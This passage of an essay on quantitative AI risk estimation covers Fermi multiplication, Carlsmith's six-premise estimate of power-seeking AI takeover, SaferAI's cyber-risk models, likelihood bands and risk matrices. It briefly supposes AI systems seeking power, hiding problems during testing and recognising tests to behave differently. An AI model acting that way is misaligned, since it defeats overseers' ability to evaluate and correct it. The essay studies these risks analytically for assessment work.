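The product is more uncertain if the errors in the four guesses are positively correlated. For example, an assessor who underestimates how capable a model is may make all four guesses too low. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of errors, the standard deviation of the product rises from a factor of 9 to a factor of 32. With perfect correlation it is a factor of 81, because four errors of a factor of three in the same direction multiply to 81. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that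 published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events.

Dependence between the events themselves can also shift the best guess. In the payments example, the approver missed 8% of ordinary planted errors. Suppose that half of the large wrong payments involve a forged invoice, and that the approver misses 40% of those and still misses 8% of the rest. The fourth factor should then be 24%, which triples the yearly chance from that route to about 7%. The assessor's mistake would have been to use the average miss rate instead of the miss rate for large payments.

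### Why multiplying single best guesses misleads

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why nobody has seen any sign of other civilisations when the galaxy has so many stars. People usually approach the question with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations by multiplying seven factors, such as the fraction of stars with planets. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the puzzle arises largely because people use a single number for each factor.

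The simplest example in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" multiplies nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, to get the chance of a civilisation at any given star. With the best single guess of 0.1 for each factor, that chance is 1 in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range and multiplies them, the galaxy is empty in 21% of the draws. The average is still 100 civilisations because a few draws give very large numbers, but in half the draws the expected number is below about nine.

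The same mistake is easy to make with AI risk. Suppose an assessor's best guesses multiply to three major attacks a year. If that rate were certain, the chance of a year without an attack would be only 5%. If the rate is uncertain by a factor of nine, as with the four guesses above, the chance is about 26%, so a first year without attacks would not refute the estimate. For rare events, treating the best guess as certain understates the overall probability, because the true rate could be much higher.

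Calling the result an order-of-magnitude estimate doesn't solve the problem, as Sandberg and colleagues point out, because uncertainty about the factors may spread the answer over far more than a few orders of magnitude. Published estimates of the number of civilisations span 11 orders of magnitude. When they recombined the values that different researchers had used for each factor, the low tail of the resulting distribution alone covered more than 30 orders of magnitude, and there was a 30% chance that the expected number was below one.

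The input with the widest range contributes most of the uncertainty in the result. Multiplying five inputs, each known to within a factor of 2, by a sixth known to within a factor of 1,000 gives a product uncertain by a factor of about 1,200. In the Drake equation, the most uncertain input is the fraction of suitable planets on which life arises, where Sandberg and colleagues put the uncertainty at 200 orders of magnitude or more. People assessing AI risk may have a similar input when they estimate the chance that a system far more capable than any tested so far would behave as intended.

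### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known Fermi estimate of catastrophe from AI is based on almost no data. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that by 2070 AI systems will permanently take power from humanity and thereby destroy most of the value of its future. It assigns a probability to each of six premises, assuming that the earlier premises are true.

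| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and beat the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
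| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth premises reduce the total most. On the third, Carlsmith thought ordinary testing would reveal many problems before release, and was unsure how often a system would hide them. On the fifth, he thought the world would have a good chance of stopping the process, because $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, seemed far short of the defeat of all humanity.

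Carlsmith called the result unstable. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations came to mind. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to above 10%. Small changes to the premises would be enough to do that. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% doubles the product, and nobody could show that 46% was a better figure than 40%. Someone repeating the exercise today would probably put the first premise close to 100%, given what AI agents can now do, which alone would raise the original 5% to about 8%.

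### The objections to splitting

One common objection, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy", is that people hesitate to call anything 95% likely, so each extra step pulls the total down. If six steps each have a true probability of 95%, the product is 74%, but an assessor who feels uncomfortable going above 80% would get 26%. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. By the fifth premise, for instance, governments and companies have already failed to prevent $1 trillion of damage, which ought to lower confidence in how they will handle what comes next.

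Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) and gave much higher figures. He used a three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% |
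| Unsafe ones disempower humanity, with catastrophic results | 20% | 95% |
| Product | About 5% | 77% |

Carlsmith wrote the shorter version partly to test for the bias. It gave about the same answer as the six-premise version, which suggests that the low estimate did not come from the number of steps. The test is weak, as Carlsmith admitted, because someone who has spent months with the six premises will tend to choose three numbers for the shorter version that agree with them. A better test would give each version to different people who had seen neither.

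A second reply is that using fewer steps can also bias an estimate, by hiding how many things have to happen. Some outcomes need many conditions, and for those a low product is correct. But people disagree about whether safety or catastrophe is the outcome that needs many conditions. If 20 developers each have a 95% chance of avoiding disaster and all of them must succeed, the chance that humanity is safe is only 36%. An assessor who starts from what safety requires may therefore estimate a much higher risk than one who starts from what catastrophe requires.

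The comparison with Soares also shows that splitting an estimate into premises helps locate the source of a disagreement. The two totals differ by a factor of about 17. Measured in logarithms, the third premise accounts for 55% of that gap and the first for only 10%. Agreeing on when powerful AI will arrive would therefore narrow the gap only slightly, so it would be more useful to discuss whether people could contain unsafe systems after deployment.

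Another objection is that the premises leave out other routes to the same catastrophe. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or accidentally release one that nobody thought attractive to deploy. Carlsmith accepts this and calls the 5% a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. Carlsmith would add only one or two percentage points for the missing routes, because the worry would be far smaller if any of the premises were false. Soares also adds something for them. As with the bank-details fraud, the best remedy is a separate line for "other routes", so that readers can see how much the assessor has added.

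Biases can also raise the estimate. Carlsmith worried that detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong, and that most of the people he discussed his report with were already concerned about AI.

### Ord's single estimate

Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 10, give or take a factor of three, is a single overall judgement about AI risk over the next hundred years. It avoids the multiple stage fallacy because it has no stages, and it can include routes to catastrophe that nobody has listed. But because it isn't built from stated premises, a reader who thinks the figure should be 1 in 1,000 has no specific claim to dispute.

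Ord's margin of error is narrower than the 1% to 40% that Carlsmith got by varying the premises. Leaving out the steps doesn't remove their uncertainty, so the narrower margin needs more justification. Ord also co-wrote "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox", which showed how far users of the Drake equation had underestimated their uncertainty.

The two estimates look closer once they cover the same period. If Ord's 10% were spread evenly over the century, about 5% would fall within the 49 years from 2021 to 2070, which matches Carlsmith's original total. The match is weak confirmation, because the risk is unlikely to be spread evenly and Ord's event includes disasters from unaligned AI that don't involve seeking power. Carlsmith's estimate was also not independent of Ord's, since Carlsmith had read Ord's book and took the definition of existential catastrophe from it.

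An assessor can use both methods by writing down an overall judgement before doing any multiplication. If the judgement is 1 in 10 and the product is 1 in 200, the assessor should check whether the calculation left out a route to the outcome or gave some premises too low a probability. The judgement may equally be wrong, particularly if it rests on a vivid story.

### SaferAI's cyber risk models

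SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management, has taken the fully quantitative approach, with a probability distribution for every factor. In December 2025 Murray, Quarks and colleagues, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published nine models of cyberattacks. The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gave 560 possibilities, which the team cut to nine.
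2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The chance of success is split further into the stages of an attack.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, from incident records and case studies.
4. Choose measurements of AI ability that bear on the factors. The team used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench.
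5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for every factor and multiplies them, building up a distribution of yearly damage in dollars.

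In each draw, the computer takes all the factors from the same expert. This preserves some of the correlation between errors, because an expert who expects AI to help attackers a lot at one stage may expect the same at others.

The team tested whether reviewers would notice bad numbers by sending one expert twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with their justifications. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and three false numbers, and an expert who can spot a wrong estimate for today's attacks may not be able to produce an accurate one for future AI.

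Nine human experts estimated the risk from one scenario, in which moderately capable criminals attack small companies with ransomware. Estimating one scenario can take people who know both AI and security up to a month of part-time work, so the team used language models to simulate experts for the other eight scenarios. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the language models' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, so three factors that are each 70% too low make the product too low by a factor of 37. The humans' estimate of how much AI raises the total risk was sometimes more than ten times the language models'.

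In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage. In the other two, espionage by elite state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies, it appeared to lower the damage. Murray and colleagues think this apparent drop is partly an artefact. The language models predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Removing the long upper tail from a range lowers its average, even if the best guess stays the same.

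The results are uncertain, so the team presents them as illustrations, not forecasts, and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. The human experts gave wider and more lopsided ranges for more capable AI, and some judged their own uncertainty much better than others. One expert apparently hadn't looked at the baseline and gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of it.

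Several simplifications probably make the totals too low. Standard models of this kind include a "leak" term for routes nobody has listed, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero. They expect the method to underestimate rare, very large losses and recommend modelling those separately. They also treat the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success, though easier attacks should attract more criminals. If AI doubled the success rate and that doubled the number of attackers, the damage would quadruple, but a model with a fixed number of attackers would show it only doubling. But the models also assume that defenders don't improve their protection in response, which could make the totals too high.

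*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks for this kind of problem. These are diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it, and assessors can update the estimate as evidence arrives. SaferAI already builds its models as Bayesian networks but leaves out many of the links between events, because experts would have to estimate each one with little evidence.

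The main advantage of publishing every factor is that other people can find the mistakes. If a model predicts that AI will increase ransomware damage tenfold and the yearly loss figures hardly change, Murray and colleagues would take that as strong evidence against the model and recheck its inputs. Finding the cause of the error would be hard because AI and the attacks both change from year to year, but the team could at least compare its assumed number of attackers and success rates with what security companies observe.

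## Placing an uncertain estimate in a band

An estimate built from guessed factors can easily be off by a factor of nine in either direction, while most bands span only a factor of ten. The assessor still has to choose one band, and two defensible choices can be two bands apart.

Suppose an assessor estimates the chance that an AI agent exceeds its written permissions and costs a company at least $1 million within a year. The best guess is 3 in 10,000, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the best guess is the median, so the true value is equally likely to lie above or below it. The table shows how likely the true value is to fall in each band and how much each band contributes to the mean.

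| Band | Chance that the true probability is in it | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 32% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 38% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 24% | 19% |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 6% | 39% |
| 1 in 10 or more | 0.6% | 37% |

### Which band to report

The simplest choice is the most likely band, here 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. It shows readers where the assessor's best guess lies. But readers will probably assume that the true value is inside the band, and there is a 62% chance that it isn't. A small change in the best guess can also change which band is chosen. If the best guess were 2 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000, the bottom band would be the most likely, by less than one percentage point.

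The assessor could instead give the chance that the risk falls in each band, as in the table. This takes little extra work if the estimate comes from a simulation like those of Murray and colleagues, because the assessor only has to count the simulated values in each band. Readers learn much more from the full set of chances, but someone who needs a single rating will have to pick a row and may pick the wrong one.

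Even an estimate from incident records can straddle a boundary between bands. Apostolakis, a specialist in nuclear risk, calculates a core-damage rate from one accident, at Three Mile Island, in 3,839 years of American reactor operation. The mean is 2.6 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a 90% range from 1.4 in 100,000 to 7.8 in 10,000. A curve fitted to these figures gives about a 32% chance that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 and a 66% chance that it is in the next band up. Apostolakis rejects the calculation for today's reactors because regulators and operators made major changes after the accident. Spreading the estimate across bands doesn't account for doubt about whether old records still apply unless the assessor adds it.

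A cautious assessor may prefer to report the highest credible band, which requires a cut-off for "credible". If the cut-off is a 5% chance that the true value is in that band or a higher one, the agent's rating is 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. With a cut-off of 10%, it is one band lower. The assessor therefore has to state the cut-off and explain that the rating is a cautious limit, because a reader who mistook it for a best guess would think the risk about 100 times higher than the assessor does. An advantage of this method is that evidence which reduces the uncertainty can lower the rating. If the developer halved the standard deviation to half an order of magnitude, the rating at the 5% cut-off would drop by one band even though the best guess stayed the same.

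### Why the mean can be a band higher than the median

The mean of the agent estimate is much higher than its median, because a risk ten times the median raises the average more than a risk one-tenth of the median lowers it. The median is 3 in 10,000, but the values one order of magnitude either side of it, 3 in 100,000 and 3 in 1,000, already average about 1.5 in 1,000.

For a lognormal distribution, the mean is the median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation in natural logarithms. A standard deviation of one order of magnitude is 2.303 in those units, so the mean is about 14 times the median, or 4.3 in 1,000. A small part of that mean comes from values above 1, which are impossible for a probability. Capping them at 1 lowers the mean to about 4 in 1,000, which is still one band above the median.

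More than three-quarters of the mean comes from the roughly 6% chance that the true probability is above 1 in 100, so the mean depends mostly on the part of the distribution for which the assessor has the least evidence. It also depends heavily on the spread. With a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, the mean would be only 1.9 times the median and would stay in the same band. In the earlier payments example, where the typical error was a factor of 2.4, the mean is about 1.5 times the median.

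The right figure depends on the decision.

| Figure | Value | Band | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Comparing the central views of different assessors |
| Mean | About 4 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Setting insurance premiums or a budget for safeguards |
| 95th percentile | 1.3 in 100 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Checking, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below a limit |

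If an insurer covered 5,000 companies for $1 million each and set premiums by the median, it would collect $1.5 million a year to cover expected claims of about $20 million. It might do well for years, because there is an even chance that the true rate is below the median. But if the rate were 1 in 100, the insurer would face claims of $50 million a year.

The mean is also the right estimate for a single event. An assessor who thinks the chance of a catastrophe is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, with equal confidence in each, should bet as if the chance were about 1 in 200. Unlike medians, means can be added. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets power companies add the mean risks from fires, floods and other hazards to get a plant's total, and tells them to account for the uncertainty when they compare that total with its guidelines.

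If a report can give only one rating, the best choice is usually the band that contains the mean, because most readers will use the rating to decide what to do about the risk. The report should also give the median and the spread, so that readers can tell whether a high rating reflects a high best guess or mostly uncertainty.

### How sure an assessor has to be

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have long faced this problem. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) asked how certain an engineer needs to be before assigning a system to one of the factor-of-ten safety integrity levels (SILs). In their example, the most likely failure probability is 3 in 1,000 per demand, in the middle of SIL 2. If the engineer is only 67% sure that the system is in SIL 2 or better, the mean failure probability is 1 in 100, at the boundary with the weaker SIL 1. The standard deviation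 in this case is only about a factor of 2.5, much less than in the agent example.

The three researchers also asked 12 experts to judge a real safety function. The experts heard a presentation, requested more information and discussed their views. Three had serious doubts and gave very high failure rates. The others were about 90% confident that the system was in SIL 2 or better, but their answers again implied a failure probability of 1 in 100.

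These results support safety assessors' existing habit of claiming one band worse than the evidence suggests. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes a case from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The reactor's emergency shutdown software originally needed a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000 per demand, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system could be credited with more reliability, and regulators accepted the software on that basis. Later testing supported 1 in 1,000 with high confidence.

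One band of caution may not be enough to cover an expert's doubt about an estimate. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 and says nothing more. In the worst case consistent with that statement, there is a 99% chance that the probability is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 1% chance that the system is certain to fail. The chance of failure on the next demand is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1 in 99. In general, someone who has doubt x that the probability is below y can guarantee only that the chance of failure is at most x + y − xy.

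The expert claimed 1 in 10,000, but nearly all of the guaranteed figure comes from the 1% doubt. To guarantee even 1 in 1,000 from the same claim, the expert would need to be 99.91% sure of it. Guaranteeing 1 in 100,000 from any claim would require more than 99.999% confidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that anyone would believe an expert who claimed to be that sure.

The result depends on the extreme assumption of certain failure. If the expert could show that the claim was wrong by a factor of 100 at most, the probability of failure in the remaining 1% of cases would be 1 in 100 instead of 1. The guaranteed figure would then be about 2 in 10,000, roughly fifty times lower. The factor of 100 is hard to defend, though, because the doubt may come from a mistake that the expert hasn't thought of.

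Successful operation can greatly lower an uncertain estimate. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% sure that a system's failure probability is below 5 in 10,000. Before any tests, the expert can guarantee only a failure probability of about 1 in 95. This improves to 3 in 1,000 after one demand without a failure, and to 5.7 in 10,000 after 50. Even a few successes help this much because they rule out the worst possibilities, such as a system that always fails. More testing never brings the figure below the original 5 in 10,000 unless the expert also gives some chance to the system having no faults.

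As in any reliability test, the demands have to resemble real use, including attacks. The method helps little in estimating a yearly probability of catastrophe, because each "demand" is then a year and 50 successes would take 50 years.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply similar reasoning to the argument behind an estimate. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

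P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its reasoning is right. Suppose that figure is 1 in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw in the reasoning is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe given such a flaw is also 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. The worst case in the previous section uses the same formula with P(X | not A) set to 1.

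Any defensible estimate is therefore at least the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw. Both chances are hard to estimate.

Ord and colleagues cite several kinds of evidence for a flaw rate of at least 1 in 1,000. A statistical model of retractions suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospitals get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an error. One analysis of whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

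This evidence shows that mistakes are common, but most don't reverse a conclusion. The statistical errors were largely slips in rounding and transcription. The collider analysis was also flawed, since it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety even though nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Two researchers noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit on the risk was below 1 in a trillion a year, while the original was 2 in a billion. An assessor who counts every such flaw in P(not A) must therefore use a low P(X | not A).

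According to the essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, if an argument fails, people should return to roughly the probability they would have given without it. An argument that someone trusts 99% can then lower their probability by at most a factor of 100, however small the number it produces. The essay makes an exception for a fair lottery with a billion players. Someone who has misunderstood how the lottery works still has no reason to think that a particular player is favoured, so they can keep 1 in a billion as that player's chance of winning.

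For AI, people disagree most about this starting point. Suppose two assessors both think there is a 1% chance that a developer's safety argument is wrong. If it is wrong, one puts the chance that the model causes a catastrophe at 1 in 10, and the other at 1 in 10,000. Their lower limits on the risk are then 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, three bands apart. A report that gives only the final band would not show why they differ.

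Critics have also objected that an error in an argument could just as well mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues answer that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. Critics also worry that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can fully rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it. The reasoning is also fairly robust to doubt. Even if there were a 90% chance that it was wrong and the original estimate of 1 in a billion should stand, the overall probability would still be about 1 in 10 million.

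The formula is most useful for checking extremely small estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had studied the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance that it would cause a black-hole disaster. If there were a 1-in-10,000 chance that the argument behind that figure was flawed, and a 1-in-a-million chance of disaster if it was, the overall probability would be 1 in 10 billion. That may be low enough to ignore, but it is 30 orders of magnitude higher than 1 in 10⁴⁰.

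AI developers face a much tighter constraint. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. This part argued that a model could not help with cyberattacks. It had only seven components, but all of them had to hold, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each. The researchers thought this would be very hard to achieve. Even 95% confidence leaves a 5% chance that the argument fails. To defend a probability of harm below 1 in 10,000, the developer would also have to show that the harm has less than a 1-in-500 chance of happening if the argument fails.

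Adding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first can lower the limit. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, both are wrong only 1 time in 10,000. Physicists did something like this for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes would evaporate, and that stable ones would be dangerous only if they could quickly shed their electric charge, which they probably couldn't. They also argued that if even this were wrong, dangerous black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. For an AI model, tests of its abilities and records of its use might serve as separate arguments. But they wouldn't be separate if the model can recognise a test and behave differently, because one mistake about its honesty could undermine both.

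A developer can also make a weaker claim. Barrett and colleagues write that confidence will be low in a claim of "no cyber risk" but may be higher in a claim that the probability of a stated amount of harm does not exceed a stated maximum. A well-supported "below 1 in 100" can therefore be more useful to a decision-maker than a poorly supported "below 1 in 10,000".

### What forecasters lose by rounding

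Assessors may know more than a factor-of-ten band lets them express, even though such a band has so far seemed narrow compared with the uncertainty. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest test of this. The test used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015, in a tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. One question was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

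The forecasters gave percentages. Friedman and colleagues measured their accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The researchers then rounded every forecast to the midpoint of a wider category and calculated how much worse the score became on each question.

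The table gives the average loss of accuracy, with the median in brackets. Superforecasters are those who finished in the top 2% in a tournament year.

| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven unequal ones, from Directive 203 | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven equal ones | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Three equal ones | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Two equal ones | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

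Friedman and colleagues conclude that vague categories consistently waste information. Their figures support this strongly for two or three categories, but with seven, the typical loss across all forecasters was only about 1%, which many organisations would accept in exchange for a simpler scale. The best forecasters lost more, and could on average make reliable use of about 11 categories.

The largest percentages look worse than they are because superforecasters' original scores were so close to zero. If one of them gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to about 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal categories, raises the score to 0.0051. That is nearly 13 times worse, but the absolute change is less than 0.005.

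When the researchers rounded only the forecasts between 0% and 14%, the typical score for all forecasters improved by 0.5%, which suggests that many of them had been too confident. Superforecasters' typical score got 32% worse, so their fine distinctions between small probabilities were informative. But superforecasters had shown their skill on hundreds of questions with known answers, and nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes.

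The questions also had short horizons, with the average forecast made 76 days before its question closed. Accuracy fell in much the same way for shorter and longer horizons within the tournament, but none of the questions resembled a five-year forecast about a technology that may change completely in that time.

### Why the study doesn't settle the case for factor-of-ten bands

The Brier score differs little between very small probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1 in 1,000 scores a millionth and a forecast of 1 in a million scores a trillionth. Both are very close to the perfect score of zero, although the first forecast puts the risk a thousand times higher than the second.

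A logarithmic score separates them much better. It uses the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it heavily penalises anyone who called an event nearly impossible before it occurred. For a true chance of 1 in 1,000, the table shows how much worse a forecaster would score on average than someone who reported that chance correctly.

| Reported chance | Loss by Brier score | Loss by logarithmic score |
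|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 85% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 18% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 75% |

The Brier score penalizes understating the risk by a factor of 1,000 only slightly more than understating it by a factor of ten, and both penalties are small. The logarithmic score penalizes both errors heavily, with a penalty about four times as large for the larger error.

Friedman and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with a logarithmic score. Under this score, a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the event happens, so they changed all forecasts of 0% to 1%. This is sensible for political questions, but it treats someone who meant 1 in a million as if they had said 1 in 100.

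Even a better scoring rule would not have been enough. If all 380 questions had been about events with a true chance of 1 in 1,000, there would have been a 68% chance that none of the events happened. If none did, someone who always said "1 in a million" would have beaten someone who correctly said "1 in 1,000" on either score. It would take about 3,000 such questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event.

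The logarithmic score can at least measure how much an ideal forecaster would lose by reporting a band. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the forecaster knows each one exactly. Replacing every forecast with the band's midpoint would worsen the average score by about 2.5%, compared with 18% in the table for a forecaster who is too low by a factor of ten. For rare events, an assessor will usually gain more by improving the estimate than by reporting it more precisely.

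The tournament does provide evidence against the top band of a factor-of-ten scale, which covers everything from 10% to 100%. For forecasts in that range, this is coarser than splitting probabilities into two equal categories, which reduced the forecasters' accuracy by 31%. Most of the tournament's questions were about events for which people can learn to tell a 20% chance from a 60% chance. An assessor whose estimate for an AI incident falls in the top band should report the percentage.

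## Combining bands into a rating of risk

To decide which hazards to deal with first, assessors need to know severity as well as likelihood. Most combine the two in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood bands on one side and severity bands on the other, where each cell has a rating. These ratings can rank hazards in the wrong order, and many hazards rated low can add up to a high total risk.

### How two bands make a cell

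The table shows part of a matrix with factor-of-ten bands. Each cell gives the range of expected deaths per year, from the product of the two bands' lower limits to the product of their upper limits.

| Probability per year | 10 to 100 deaths | 100 to 1,000 deaths | 1,000 to 10,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 0.1 to 10 | 1 to 100 | 10 to 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.01 to 1 | 0.1 to 10 | 1 to 100 |
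| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.01 to 1 | 0.1 to 10 |

Cells with equal expected harm lie on diagonals that run from top left to bottom right. An assessor can find a cell's diagonal by adding exponents. For example, the band that starts at 1 in 1,000 has the exponent −3, and the band that starts at 100 deaths has the exponent 2. The sum is −1, so the lowest expected number of deaths in the cell where they meet is 10⁻¹, or 0.1. The International Maritime Organization's matrix for ships likewise adds a frequency index to a severity index, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* explains that the sum is in effect the logarithm of the risk.

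Many organisations multiply scores instead. *Risk matrix*, from New Zealand's transport agency (NZTA), gives an example that scores likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A "rare" and "catastrophic" hazard gets 1 × 5 = 5, and an "unlikely" and "moderate" one gets 2 × 3 = 6. If every step on both scales were a factor of ten, the catastrophic hazard would have ten times the expected harm of the moderate one, despite its lower score.

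The ranking produced by multiplying scores also depends on which end of the scale is numbered 1. Suppose that, on five-point scales, one hazard scores 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity, and another scores 3 for both. The products are 5 and 9, so the second hazard looks worse. If both scales are reversed so that 1 is the worst score, the first hazard scores 1 and 5 and the second still scores 3 for both. The products are still 5 and 9, but a lower product now means a higher risk, so the first hazard looks worse. Adding the scores gives a tie in both cases. Both numberings are used in practice. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises a review by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel of 30 oil-industry papers that used matrices, and five of those papers numbered their scales downwards.

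### How a matrix reverses two hazards

Even a matrix that adds exponents can put two hazards in the wrong order. Hazard A has a probability of 0.009 and would kill 900 people, so its expected toll is 8.1 deaths. Hazard B has a probability of 0.011 and would kill 110 people, so its expected toll is 1.2 deaths. Both are in the severity band from 100 to 1,000 deaths, but B's probability is just above the band boundary of 1 in 100 and A's is just below it. B therefore gets the higher rating, although A's expected toll is almost seven times as large.

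This happens because each cell spans a factor of 100, since both bands are a factor of ten wide. A's cell covers 0.1 to 10 expected deaths and B's covers 1 to 100, so they overlap between 1 and 10. Cells two diagonals apart don't overlap, so a two-step difference in rating always reflects a real difference in expected harm. Hazards one step apart are in the wrong order about 1 time in 24, if every position within a band is equally likely on a logarithmic scale.

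Range compression means giving the same rating to risks that differ greatly in size, and it is worst in bands with no upper limit. Thomas and his co-authors describe a typical matrix whose top category starts at $20 million. A loss of $20 million and one of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost in the Macondo blowout, would get the same severity score.

Open-ended bands can also rank two risks in the wrong order. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. The car scores 2 for amount and 3 for frequency, which multiply to 6. The plane scores 4 and 1, which multiply to 4. But the plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car only 26. (Krisper puts the car's total at about 100 litres, which understates the reversal.) Adding the scores would give a tie at 5, which is still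 wrong. The scores are not true logarithms, because the top band for amount covers everything above 10 litres and the steps in frequency vary from a factor of about 4 to a factor of 12.

### Cox's conditions

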